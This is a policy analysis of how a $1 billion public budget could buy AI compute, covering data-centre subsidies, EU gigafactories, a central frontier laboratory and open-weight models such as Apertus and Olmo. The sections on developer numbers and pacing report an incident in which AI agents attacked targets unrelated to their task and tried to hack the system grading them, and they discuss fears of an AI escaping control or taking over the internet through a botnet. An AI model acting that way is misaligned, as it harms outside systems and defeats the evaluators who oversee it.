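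The alternative to buying chips is renting them. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its supply grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. If its average supply was the midpoint of those figures, it paid about $15,000 per H100-equivalent for the year. Rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, which would make the current figure nearly $20,000. At that price, $1 billion rents about 10,000 H100-equivalents for five years. The rent covers electricity and maintenance, which a buyer would pay for separately, but the public would not own the chips when the rental ends.

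### Would the companies have built it anyway?

Support adds only the capacity that companies would not have built without it. Georgia has measured this effect twice for its sales tax exemption, which began in 2018, and got very different results.

In 2022 Georgia could not publish tax data on its data-centre exemption because too few companies had used it. The evaluators instead assumed, based on a 2019 Virginia study, that the exemption was responsible for 90% of data-centre construction. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) used much better data: state records on 34 data centres that had used or applied for the exemption, and a commercial database of data centres in all 50 states. Its statistical model, which allowed for competing exemptions in neighbouring states, estimated that only 30% of construction in Georgia was due to the exemption and that the other 70% would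 have happened anyway.

Georgia's tax exemption for data centres cost the state an estimated $474 million in 2025. The state got back about $42 million from the extra construction and operations, or 9 cents per dollar. Even if none of the data centres that used the exemption would have been built without it, the state would have recovered only about 29 cents per dollar. Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts (2025) credited the exemption with 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operating jobs, at a net cost of $42,646 per job. Construction lasts only two or three years, and if only the operating jobs are counted, the net cost is about $264,000 per job for 2025 alone.

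Supporters of the exemptions point to the wider economy. Justice and Shepherd project that each dollar of tax Georgia forgoes between 2018 and 2030 will add $2.86 to the state's economic output, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on public services. Cardinal News cites JLARC's finding that each $1 million of Virginia's exemption produced 84 jobs and $6.1 million in personal income, more than any other type of incentive except grants. Virginia also recovered 48 cents in tax for each dollar it gave up. These results depend on how much construction the evaluators attribute to the exemption. If JLARC still attributed 90% of construction to it, using 30% instead would reduce the 48 cents to 16.

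George Mason University (2022) reported that industry experts expected many developers to stop considering Virginia if the exemption ended. The industry has an interest in that answer. However, companies do plan large sites many years ahead, and Justice and Shepherd also warn that tax uncertainty could discourage them. The 30% estimate is the better guide to the current boom because it uses recent data on actual projects. But it comes from one model of one state, and its data include announced projects that companies may never build. Georgia had 63 active data centres in December 2025 and another 249 announced.

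A low additional share can still be good value if the subsidy is small compared with the investment. If the public pays a share s of a project's cost, and a share a of the supported investment is additional, then

additional investment per public dollar = a / s

Suppose an exemption is worth 6% of a data centre's cost. Using Georgia's figure of 30% for the share of investment that is additional, each public dollar brings 0.30 / 0.06 = $5 of additional investment, so the test budget of $1 billion brings $5 billion.

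But much of Georgia's additional investment might otherwise have gone to a neighbouring state. If companies would have built nine-tenths of it elsewhere in the country, the share that is additional nationally falls to 3%, and the test budget brings only $500 million, half of what the government gave up. The effect on the world's supply of compute may be smaller still, because chips are scarce and a subsidy for data centres does little to ease the bottleneck in advanced packaging that Akimitsu measured. In the short run, a subsidy may mostly determine who gets the chips and where they go.

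### Borrowing and the Bank of England's warning

The hyperscalers can borrow far more than $1 billion, which is further reason to doubt that public money leads to investment that would not have happened anyway. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that their AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank expects AI businesses to need even more finance in 2027.

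This borrowing also makes it riskier for a government to share the companies' losses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to others. Separate companies set up for particular projects do much of the borrowing. Hyperscalers support them with leases, purchase agreements and guarantees that do not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' own accounts. The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, and warns that these could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fall.

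A public loan guarantee would add to these commitments. The government would be most likely to have to pay when other AI investments were failing and tax revenue was falling. Before offering a guarantee, it would need to know which lenders get paid first, and whether the parent company owes the money or only the project company does. An advance purchase is safer because the government knows the maximum cost from the start.

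If lenders stopped financing sound projects in a crisis, public money would be more likely to add capacity that nobody would otherwise build. That could justify a temporary support programme, but not a permanent tax exemption during a boom.

### The European gigafactories

The EU chose to support AI gigafactories by buying part of their computing time in advance, together with its member states. Private consortia will build, own and operate the gigafactories. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) gives the funding target as €30 billion, with €20 billion from companies and €10 billion from the EU and national governments. The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028–2034.

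| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| H100-equivalents in the first phase | at least 25,000 | at least 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents at full size | at least 75,000 | at least 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Member states must at least match the EU's money. Payments start only when a site is ready to operate, at most 18 months after the contract, and the first contract then runs for five years. The companies therefore carry the risk of delay and nearly all the construction cost, but the public may have agreed to buy computing time it doesn't need.

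The EU also pays at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion over both phases, a large site would need to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment, which is more than EuroHPC's starting estimate for the whole site. Many sites may therefore receive less than the maximum.

Independent experts help EuroHPC score the bids on technical quality, likely impact, financial feasibility, size and price. The highest-ranked bidders receive contracts. A company under European control must lead each consortium, but other members can come from any OECD country, so American companies can take part. A public governance body must approve major changes of ownership.

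Hyperscalers can also be large customers of a gigafactory, and the services they run there may be exempt from the programme's sovereignty rules. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI association, had asked EuroHPC to reject consortia in which non-European hyperscalers held a dominant position. The requirement for European leadership partly meets this request, but it does not limit how much computing time those companies can buy. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the customers large enough to make a site profitable are likely to include the companies the EU wants to depend on less. The tender does require each site to screen all its users, including those who reach it through a hyperscaler.

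The chips will also be mostly American at first. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) reports that the European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies.

EuroHPC opened its call for tenders for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 3 December for large sites. On 5 November it moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to complete their budgets, according to EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). One announced bidder, a group of Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton, plans linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for starting operations.

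At their minimum full size, the seven sites would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI alone used about that many at the end of 2025, and the world's supply tripled that year. The gigafactories could still be very useful to European researchers and companies, but they are unlikely to change who can train the largest models.

### Terms that return public value, and ways round them

What the public gets for its money depends largely on the contract. The most direct term reserves part of the capacity for public users, but operators can weaken it by supplying older chips or giving public work low priority. Under the EU tender, operators need only offer a large undivided block of chips, which training a big model requires, on a "best-efforts basis". A public laboratory could therefore pay for enough total computing time and still be unable to train such a model.

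Price limits can become outdated. The EU adjusts prices for the performance of each chip, so a bidder cannot win by offering slow chips cheaply. In the expansion phase, the price for the same performance cannot exceed the original price. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the same performance would cost about 35% as much after four years (1 / 1.3⁴), so a limit based on the original price would have little effect. A fixed price still protects buyers when rents rise, as they did in 2026.

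Open access requires the operator to serve customers other than the largest companies. The EU lets a gigafactory start with a few big customers if it has a "time-bound strategy" for attracting more. An operator could carry out that strategy and still have few small customers, because the tender does not reserve any commercial capacity for them.

Repayment terms, often called clawbacks, require a company to return support if it misses its targets. They have little effect when the targets are easy to meet. Since 2022 a data centre in one of Georgia's smallest counties has needed to create only five jobs and invest $25 million to qualify, which is trivial for a project costing billions. A government also can't enforce targets without records. Justice and Shepherd estimated figures for some years because companies had not filed their annual reports, and WYDaily (2025) reported a call for states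 to disclose which companies receive exemptions, how much they get and whether they meet their targets. A company can also avoid repayment by signing the contract through a subsidiary with too few assets to repay anything.

| Term | Stronger wording | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | A stated number and type of chips, a maximum wait, and lower payments if the operator misses either | Public users wait longer than commercial ones |
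| Price limit | The lowest price any similar customer pays, reviewed each year | New customers pay less than the public |
| Open access | A minimum share for smaller customers, rising each year | The largest customer's share does not fall |
| Repayment | Published annual reports and a guarantee from the parent company | Reports are late, or no company ever repays anything |

A company that can easily build elsewhere may refuse such terms or ask for more money. A government has the most bargaining power when it controls something scarce, such as a site with an electricity connection. It loses much of that bargaining power once it has granted the permit or exemption.

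### When this option makes sense

Large cloud companies can add computing capacity quickly. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new equipment, and by late in the year it had cut this to weeks. OpenAI increased its capacity from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in two years, mainly by renting from such companies. The EU expects to take about two years just to get from its call for tenders to the first working gigafactories.

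Large cloud companies also have operating skills that many governments lack. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, found that many national AI projects have neither clear funding nor enough technical expertise. A company with thousands of customers can also reassign idle chips to another customer, while a small public facility may leave them unused.

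The speed and skill of large cloud companies are good reasons to buy computing time from them, but weaker reasons to subsidise their data centres. A government that needs compute within a year can get both by renting. A subsidy is easier to justify where companies would not otherwise build, for example in a region with too little private demand, and where the contract reserves capacity for the public.

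A $1 billion subsidy does little for price or choice, because it adds about 0.1% to the world's compute and brings in no new supplier. Large cloud companies probably protect model weights from theft better than a new operator would, but the subsidy adds no protection unless the contract requires it. Outside scrutiny improves only if the government gives some of the reserved computing time to independent researchers. Power becomes slightly more concentrated, because the company still decides who uses the rest of the capacity.

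## Funding one central frontier laboratory

A subsidised data centre gives a government some computing time but no say over the models that companies train there. A government could gain that say by funding a frontier laboratory, alone or with allies. Most proposals would also bring other developers' largest training runs into the project, so that one organisation would replace several. Many of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant intellectual work.

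### Four designs

The usual model for a national project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the US government. Other proposals copy CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or Intelsat, the treaty organisation that set up the first global system of communications satellites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. None of the three older projects involved AI, so parts of their columns below are inferred from how they worked.

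| | National project | CERN model | Intelsat model | US-led partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | One government | Member states, according to national income | Members, who invest capital and pay for what they use | The US, its allies, companies and investors |
| Who votes | That government alone | Member states, with one vote each | Members, with votes weighted by use | The US decides after consulting the others |
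| Who holds the weights | The government or a contractor it has vetted | The joint laboratory | The organisation, or a company that manages it | The project, in the US, and possibly licensed hosts elsewhere |
| Who may use the model | Government agencies first | Researchers in member states, perhaps everyone | Members and their customers | Users in member countries, with the US first |
| Private developers | Become contractors, or the state takes them over | Carry on separately | Bid for contracts; the treaty may bar rival projects | Join, or train smaller models |

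A government starting a national project has to decide what to do with the companies that already build frontier models. Belfield expects that buying them would cost trillions of dollars and that seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. The government could instead leave them in private hands and use a law such as the US Defense Production Act to make them fill its orders first. National projects can also be extremely secret. The US government hid much of the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice president.

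Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot. The members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other buyers would already have reserved the current one. They would install the chips in the United States under the protection of American security agencies, train one frontier model, and then decide whether to pay for a larger cluster. They would make a similar decision every one to two years. If the project went well, chip makers would sell their most advanced chips to it first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Private laboratories could still train models legally, but they would have to join the partnership or use older chips.

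People in member countries could use the model through the centre's API. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to a licensed host in each country to fine-tune and serve locally. This would give members more control but leave more copies to guard. The allies would have no formal votes, but they could object or leave. Threatening to leave would give them some influence because the US depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip-making.

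Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. The national project comes first on security, and private projects come first on feasibility, where the allied project is last. These rankings are one researcher's judgement. The ranking on misuse seems especially doubtful, because it relies on allies restraining a government that could outvote or ignore them.

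### What CERN and Intelsat show

European governments created CERN when particle accelerators became too expensive for any one of them. Its history shows that states can share such machines and commit money to them one at a time, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology with military uses. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, whereas a frontier laboratory would have to keep its most important result, the weights, secret. Belfield therefore prefers to compare a frontier laboratory to the F-35 fighter programme, which the US ran with allies whose contributions determined their access to the technology and their place in the queue. The programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

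Intelsat is more informative about voting. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. For some, including budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so with their support the US could then go ahead over European objections. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered every continent by 1969.

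The US obtained these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its votes at 40% and required COMSAT to hand over management. A similar promise might help a government start an AI project, but nobody would know who would control the project ten years later. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to AI, with the US holding 52% of the votes and members banning frontier training outside the project.

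Such a ban would be much harder to introduce now than it was for satellites. Intelsat started before a commercial satellite industry existed, and European governments had concluded that they could not build a rival. An AI project would have to displace companies that already have customers, revenue and better models than it could offer at first. Armed forces also ran their own satellites, whereas one general-purpose model can serve both a hospital and an army. Even Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted little more than a decade. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took its business, and it became a private company in 2001.

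### What $1 billion would pay for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of developing one leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the test budget could pay for one and possibly two. Keeping pace costs far more. If the first year's model costs C and the cost multiplies by g each year, then

three-year cost = C × (1 + g + g²)

At the threefold annual growth in costs that Korinek and Vipra reported (g = 3), building one model a year for three years would cost 13 times as much as the first model alone. A laboratory whose first model cost $500 million would need $6.5 billion, and a $1 billion budget would run out a third of the way through the second model. If costs only doubled each year, the laboratory would still need $3.5 billion. At threefold growth, $1 billion would last three years only if the first model cost less than $77 million.

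These sums cover only one model a year. They leave out research that never reaches a finished model, the cost of serving users, and protection against foreign intelligence services. The amount of compute that laboratories use gives a broader estimate. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading laboratories by compute, used about 620,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting that many for a year at nearly $20,000 each would cost about $12 billion, so the test budget would last a month. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would come to $150 billion over three years if its spending did not grow. Much of this compute serves customers, which a laboratory devoted to training would not need to do. A realistic cost for a central laboratory therefore lies between $6.5 billion and $150 billion, and the estimates do not separate training from other uses well enough to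 narrow the range.

Staff would also take a large share of the budget. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Five hundred people at that salary would cost $600 million over three years, excluding chip rental.

Spent entirely on compute, $1 billion would rent about 17,000 H100-equivalents for three years. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and in 2024 expected the next generation to need 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. Better training methods would make a model trained on this cluster considerably more capable than GPT-4, but it would not be a frontier model. In a joint project costing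 $150 billion, with votes in proportion to money, $1 billion would buy less than 1% of the votes. A funder with this budget could pay for a pilot or join someone else's project, but could not found a central frontier laboratory.

### The arguments over the number of developers

Competing developers have a reason to release models before testing them properly. A single central laboratory would mostly remove that pressure, although its teams might still compete with each other. Inspectors would have only one organisation to watch, and a government could give it better protection than most companies can afford. The laboratory could also slow down without losing customers to a rival.

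There is also a statistical argument for a single project. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of building a system that escapes control and does great harm. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project. The 23% figure would be lower if developers tended to make the same mistakes, because their risks would overlap. More importantly, this comparison holds only if a single project would be as careful as each of the five. It might be more careful because it could wait, or less careful because few people outside it would understand the technology well enough to object. If its risk rose above 23%, having five developers would be safer.

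The main argument against a single developer is that whoever controlled it would have capabilities nobody else could match. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes several ways this could happen. Without competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would work more closely with the government than several companies could, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Insiders could more easily train a model to serve them secretly, since fewer outside experts could expose it. Lawmakers could impose checks on the project, but a later government could remove them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep giving its customers a reason to stay.

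Forethought expects a single project's model weights to be harder to steal, but also to attract more determined thieves because they would be more valuable. It does not know which effect would be larger. Secrecy can also cause mistakes. Belfield partly blames it for Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when American officials greatly overestimated Soviet forces and too few people could check their evidence.

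### Forethought's judgement and what has happened since

Forethought concludes that centralising Western AI development is probably harmful on balance, but calls this very uncertain. It argues that concentrating power would do a lot of harm, while the safety benefits would be fairly small because governments could regulate competing laboratories and help secure them, and because China would speed up in response to a single Western project. Events in 2025 and 2026 support some of these premises better than others.

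Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense is a good example of the premise that independent laboratories restrain governments. Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude, and a court heard its case in public. The department also had contracts with three other laboratories, so it could reject Anthropic's terms without losing access to frontier AI. If there had been only one laboratory, it could have vetoed government policy by refusing, unless the government overrode it and took sole control of frontier AI.

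Some evidence also supports the idea that outsiders and rivals expose errors. Hugging Face's investigators worked out how OpenAI's models had broken into its systems, and the head of a competing laboratory used the case to argue for new rules. But the same incident supports having fewer developers, because more developers meant more chances for something to go wrong. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, the company he runs.

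The weakest premise in Forethought's argument is that regulation can control racing between Western laboratories. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They probably would not have asked if existing rules were working. Forethought did acknowledge that its conclusion could be wrong if regulation fails to control racing.

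Its claim that centralisation is not inevitable has held up well so far. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI while earning a profit for two consecutive quarters, which is hard to reconcile with a market that can support only one developer. The claims about China's response and about securing several laboratories at once remain untested, since no Western government has merged its laboratories. On current evidence, Forethought's conclusion still looks right, though for a narrower reason. The danger of concentrated power is clearer than it was in 2024, while well-regulated competition, the alternative, has yet to appear.

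### Slowing several laboratories together

Amodei's essay, published in September 2026, proposes a way to slow development without merging the laboratories. He considers this urgent partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cites the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks even an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

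His plan has three steps:

1. Each laboratory gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can inspect training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

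Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, but he is unconvinced. He argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants others to do, and that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Evaluators a laboratory invites in may be underpaid and hoping for a job there, or well paid by its investors. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the collapsed energy company Enron.

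The criticism of voluntary evaluators is persuasive, but it does less damage to the plan as a whole, because Amodei had also asked governments to make the first step compulsory. Later, in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Public money could deal with the problem of pay. Placing fifty evaluators at each of five laboratories would cost $100 million a year at $400,000 per evaluator. The test budget could fund that for ten years, or rent one laboratory's compute for a month.

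Other critics doubt the motives behind the idea or its international part. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the largest model may simply be a poor sales pitch. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". In response to Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies, the Toda Peace Institute objects that countries are unlikely to follow rules that advanced economies wrote without them.

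The United States might not need China's agreement to begin slowing AI development. *America First* raises the possibility that it could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests starting with domestic regulation, partly because weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to work with. How long a slowdown could last depends on the size of the American lead, and Chinese organisations released nearly half of the frontier models in Epoch AI's 2025 count. A single central laboratory would face the same problem with China, but it could slow down without needing rivals at home to agree.

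### Public ownership

Some American politicians and writers want the public to own the existing laboratories. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call (2026). A public fund would hold the shares and pay dividends to taxpayers. The release from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions.

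American Action Forum points out that companies would have to pay with newly issued shares, so it matters whether "50%" means half the existing number of shares or half the total after the new ones are issued. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 more, the public would own one third of it. To give the public half, the company would have to issue 100 new shares. The government would not pay for the shares, but existing shareholders would bear the cost. If a 50% stake is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion, and $1 billion would buy about 0.007% of them at market price.

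*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) goes further and compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to oligarchs. After readers took this as a call for a bailout, Ackerman clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant expropriation. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies to such proposals in general that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control on grounds of safety, jobs or shared wealth. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are always wrong. For example, few people want private companies to own nuclear weapons.

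The idea does not divide politicians neatly by party. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the Sanders bill, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill would leave several laboratories in place but give one commission a large block of votes in all of them. The commission could discourage reckless competition, but a president who controlled its members could influence every major laboratory at once.

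### Signs that a central laboratory is failing

Falling behind is the easiest failure to detect. Evaluators can give the same tests to the project's best model and the best outside model, and record the gap in months. A gap that grows for two model generations suggests the project is too small or too slow, especially if its budget is flat while private spending multiplies. Repeated delays to a computing cluster are an earlier warning, because chips lose value while the building that will house them is unfinished. If private laboratories lead by a wide margin, the project can't deliver the slower pace or closer oversight that justified it, however well it is run.

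A technically successful project may still fail its members. They should check whether allied users get each model as soon as American users do, and whether the share of work going to one supplier keeps rising. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, warns that national AI programmes have tended to fall under the influence of favoured domestic companies. Members should also check prices, because if the project is the only seller and keeps prices high while its costs fall, users are paying for the lack of competition.

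Secrecy makes loss of control over the project harder to see, but there may be signs. Outside evaluators may lose access or publish only favourable reports. The governing body may never delay a model, even after a failed test. Officials may waive a safeguard because of an emergency and not restore it, or members may learn of a theft from the press. The most serious sign would be a government using the model for something the founding agreement forbids, with no member able to stop it. A vote to cut the budget would probably be too late by then, so founders can prepare by requiring approval from several members before anyone can run a new version.

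## Funding models that anyone can run, and public compute for them

A central laboratory has to keep paying to train, secure and serve its models. A funder that publishes a model's weights can stop paying once the model is trained, because other organisations can run it at their own expense. The test budget of $1 billion should therefore achieve more if it funds a model with published weights, as long as the model is good enough that people want to use it.

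### Ways to pay

| Method | When the public pays | Who loses if the model is poor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a non-profit developer | Before the work | The public | The developer depends on the next grant |
| National model | During the work | The public | Officials choose the developers and may change the goal |
| Prize | After a developer reaches the target | The developers | Only rich developers can wait for the money |
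| Purchase commitment | After release | The developer | Hosts may earn the revenue instead of the developer |
| Public compute | During the work | The public, though it can give the chips to another project | Whoever allocates the chips decides who can build |

Prizes suit small goals better than large ones. If a model costs $300 million to develop and four equally good teams compete for one prize, each has a 25% chance of winning, so the prize has to be at least $1.2 billion for entering to make financial sense. A prize for the best translation model in a minority language would cost far less, and the losing teams could afford the loss.

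A government's purchase commitment for an open-weight model has to pay for the release itself, because any host can win a contract to serve the model and the developer may earn nothing. With a closed model, a commitment to buy its services already promises the developer revenue. For an open model, the government could, for example, pay a fixed sum for publishing the weights under an agreed licence and a smaller sum for each year of updates.

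### Switzerland's Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Users can access its weights, training data and code, and its licence allows commercial use. EPFL's *Apertus* says that CSCS contributed over 10 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour each) to Apertus and related models, and that the universities' supervisory board also provided money. A blog post, *Apertus why fully open matters more* (2026), puts the initial grant at 20 million Swiss francs.

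The largest version has 70 billion parameters and took about 6 million GPU-hours to train, according to lecture notes by tsamardzic. Renting an H100-equivalent costs nearly $20,000 a year, or about $2.28 an hour, so 10 million hours would cost around $23 million. Including the grant, the whole effort cost very roughly $50 million.

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but Ibrahim (2026) notes in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that downloads do not necessarily mean use. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative models. The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents, including its migration office's personal files, and can do so without sending them to a commercial provider. About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated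 10% for other current models.

Apertus is much weaker at programming, mathematics and reasoning than other open-weight models of similar size. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses it, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it on questions from citizens but had not yet used it for a client. Part of the gap comes from openness, because a developer that has to disclose its data can't use some of the material its competitors train on. One of the project's leaders said that Apertus does not aim to compete with private frontier models (CSCS, 2026). By that standard the Ticino contract is a success, though 70 known deployments is modest for a national project.

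### The Allen Institute's open models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, long relied on money from the estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. In 2025 it won $152 million to build open models for science, with $75 million coming from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* gives the term as five years.

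Ai2's Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters. Its final training run took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost about $3.2 million to rent. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that share applied to Olmo 3, the whole effort took 1.4 / 0.18 = 7.8 million GPU-hours, or about $18 million. Ai2 publishes its data, methods and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), so other developers don't have to repeat the same experiments.

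Researchers can use these materials for studies that weights alone do not allow. For example, Yuan He, then at Oxford, used Olmo to study how often names appear in training data and whether this makes a model treat equivalent facts differently. Ai2's grant is therefore good value as funding for outside scrutiny, although findings from a 32-billion-parameter model may not hold for the much larger ones that most people use.

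In May 2026 Ai2 brought the project's own cluster of Nvidia B300 chips online. About half of the project's money came from Nvidia. The company has a commercial reason to help, since researchers who learn on its chips tend to keep using them, but its priorities may change.

### South Korea's competition

South Korea began with a competition. The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected* reports a budget of 200 billion won (about $150 million) for the launch in August 2025. The government chose five teams to build models from scratch and aimed for 95% of the performance of the world's best. According to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025), the teams proposed licences that would let other companies use the models commercially.

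The science ministry dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026 and added a smaller company, Motif Technologies. In August it dropped Motif too, even though Motif's model had the best score on an index of AI ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage, SKT, and LG Advance in Second Dokpamo Evaluation* (2026) reports that Motif 3, which has 314 billion parameters, scored 47, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. Benchmarks counted for 40% of the evaluation, experts for 35% and users for 25%, and Motif apparently lost on usability.

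The best American model scored 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). The competition's target was 95% of that, or about 60, and the best of the three remaining teams reached 59% of the American score. The competition eliminated the model that came closest to the target, though it may have been right to value usability.

The ministry then announced a separate frontier project. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in exchange for shares, with companies matching the money. About 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, and the rest would buy training data. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said at a press briefing that 1,000 chips per team could not produce a frontier model, according to An Se-jun (2026) of the news site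 iNews24. He called competing with the richest American companies unrealistic and named China's best open models as the target.

The original competition continues, with two finalists due in February 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes a Korea University professor who expects companies and public bodies to abandon the finalists' models if the frontier project succeeds. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replies that industry often needs a cheap, fast or specialised model more than a huge one. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), lawmaker Han Dong-hoon points out that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the competition started.

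Han's criticism is fair, because staying at 95% of the leader's performance requires spending that grows as fast as the leader's. A funder could instead set a fixed target, such as translating a migration office's documents to a measured standard. It could then watch for signs of trouble by tracking the number of paying or public users, the share of downloads that become deployments, and how late promised updates arrive.

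### What $1 billion buys

This example project would train an open-weight model about six months behind the frontier, update it and serve it for a year. We start from the earlier figure of $500 million for one frontier model. Mertens and colleagues found that two years of shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute. At that rate, six months of progress is equivalent to 7.5^(1/4), or about 1.65, times as much compute, so matching the $500 million model six months later should cost around $300 million.

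| Use | Cost, $ million | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 300 | $500 million divided by 1.65 |
| Two rounds of updates | 100 | Assumes each costs one-sixth of the original training |
| Security and outside testing before release | 50 | Assumption |
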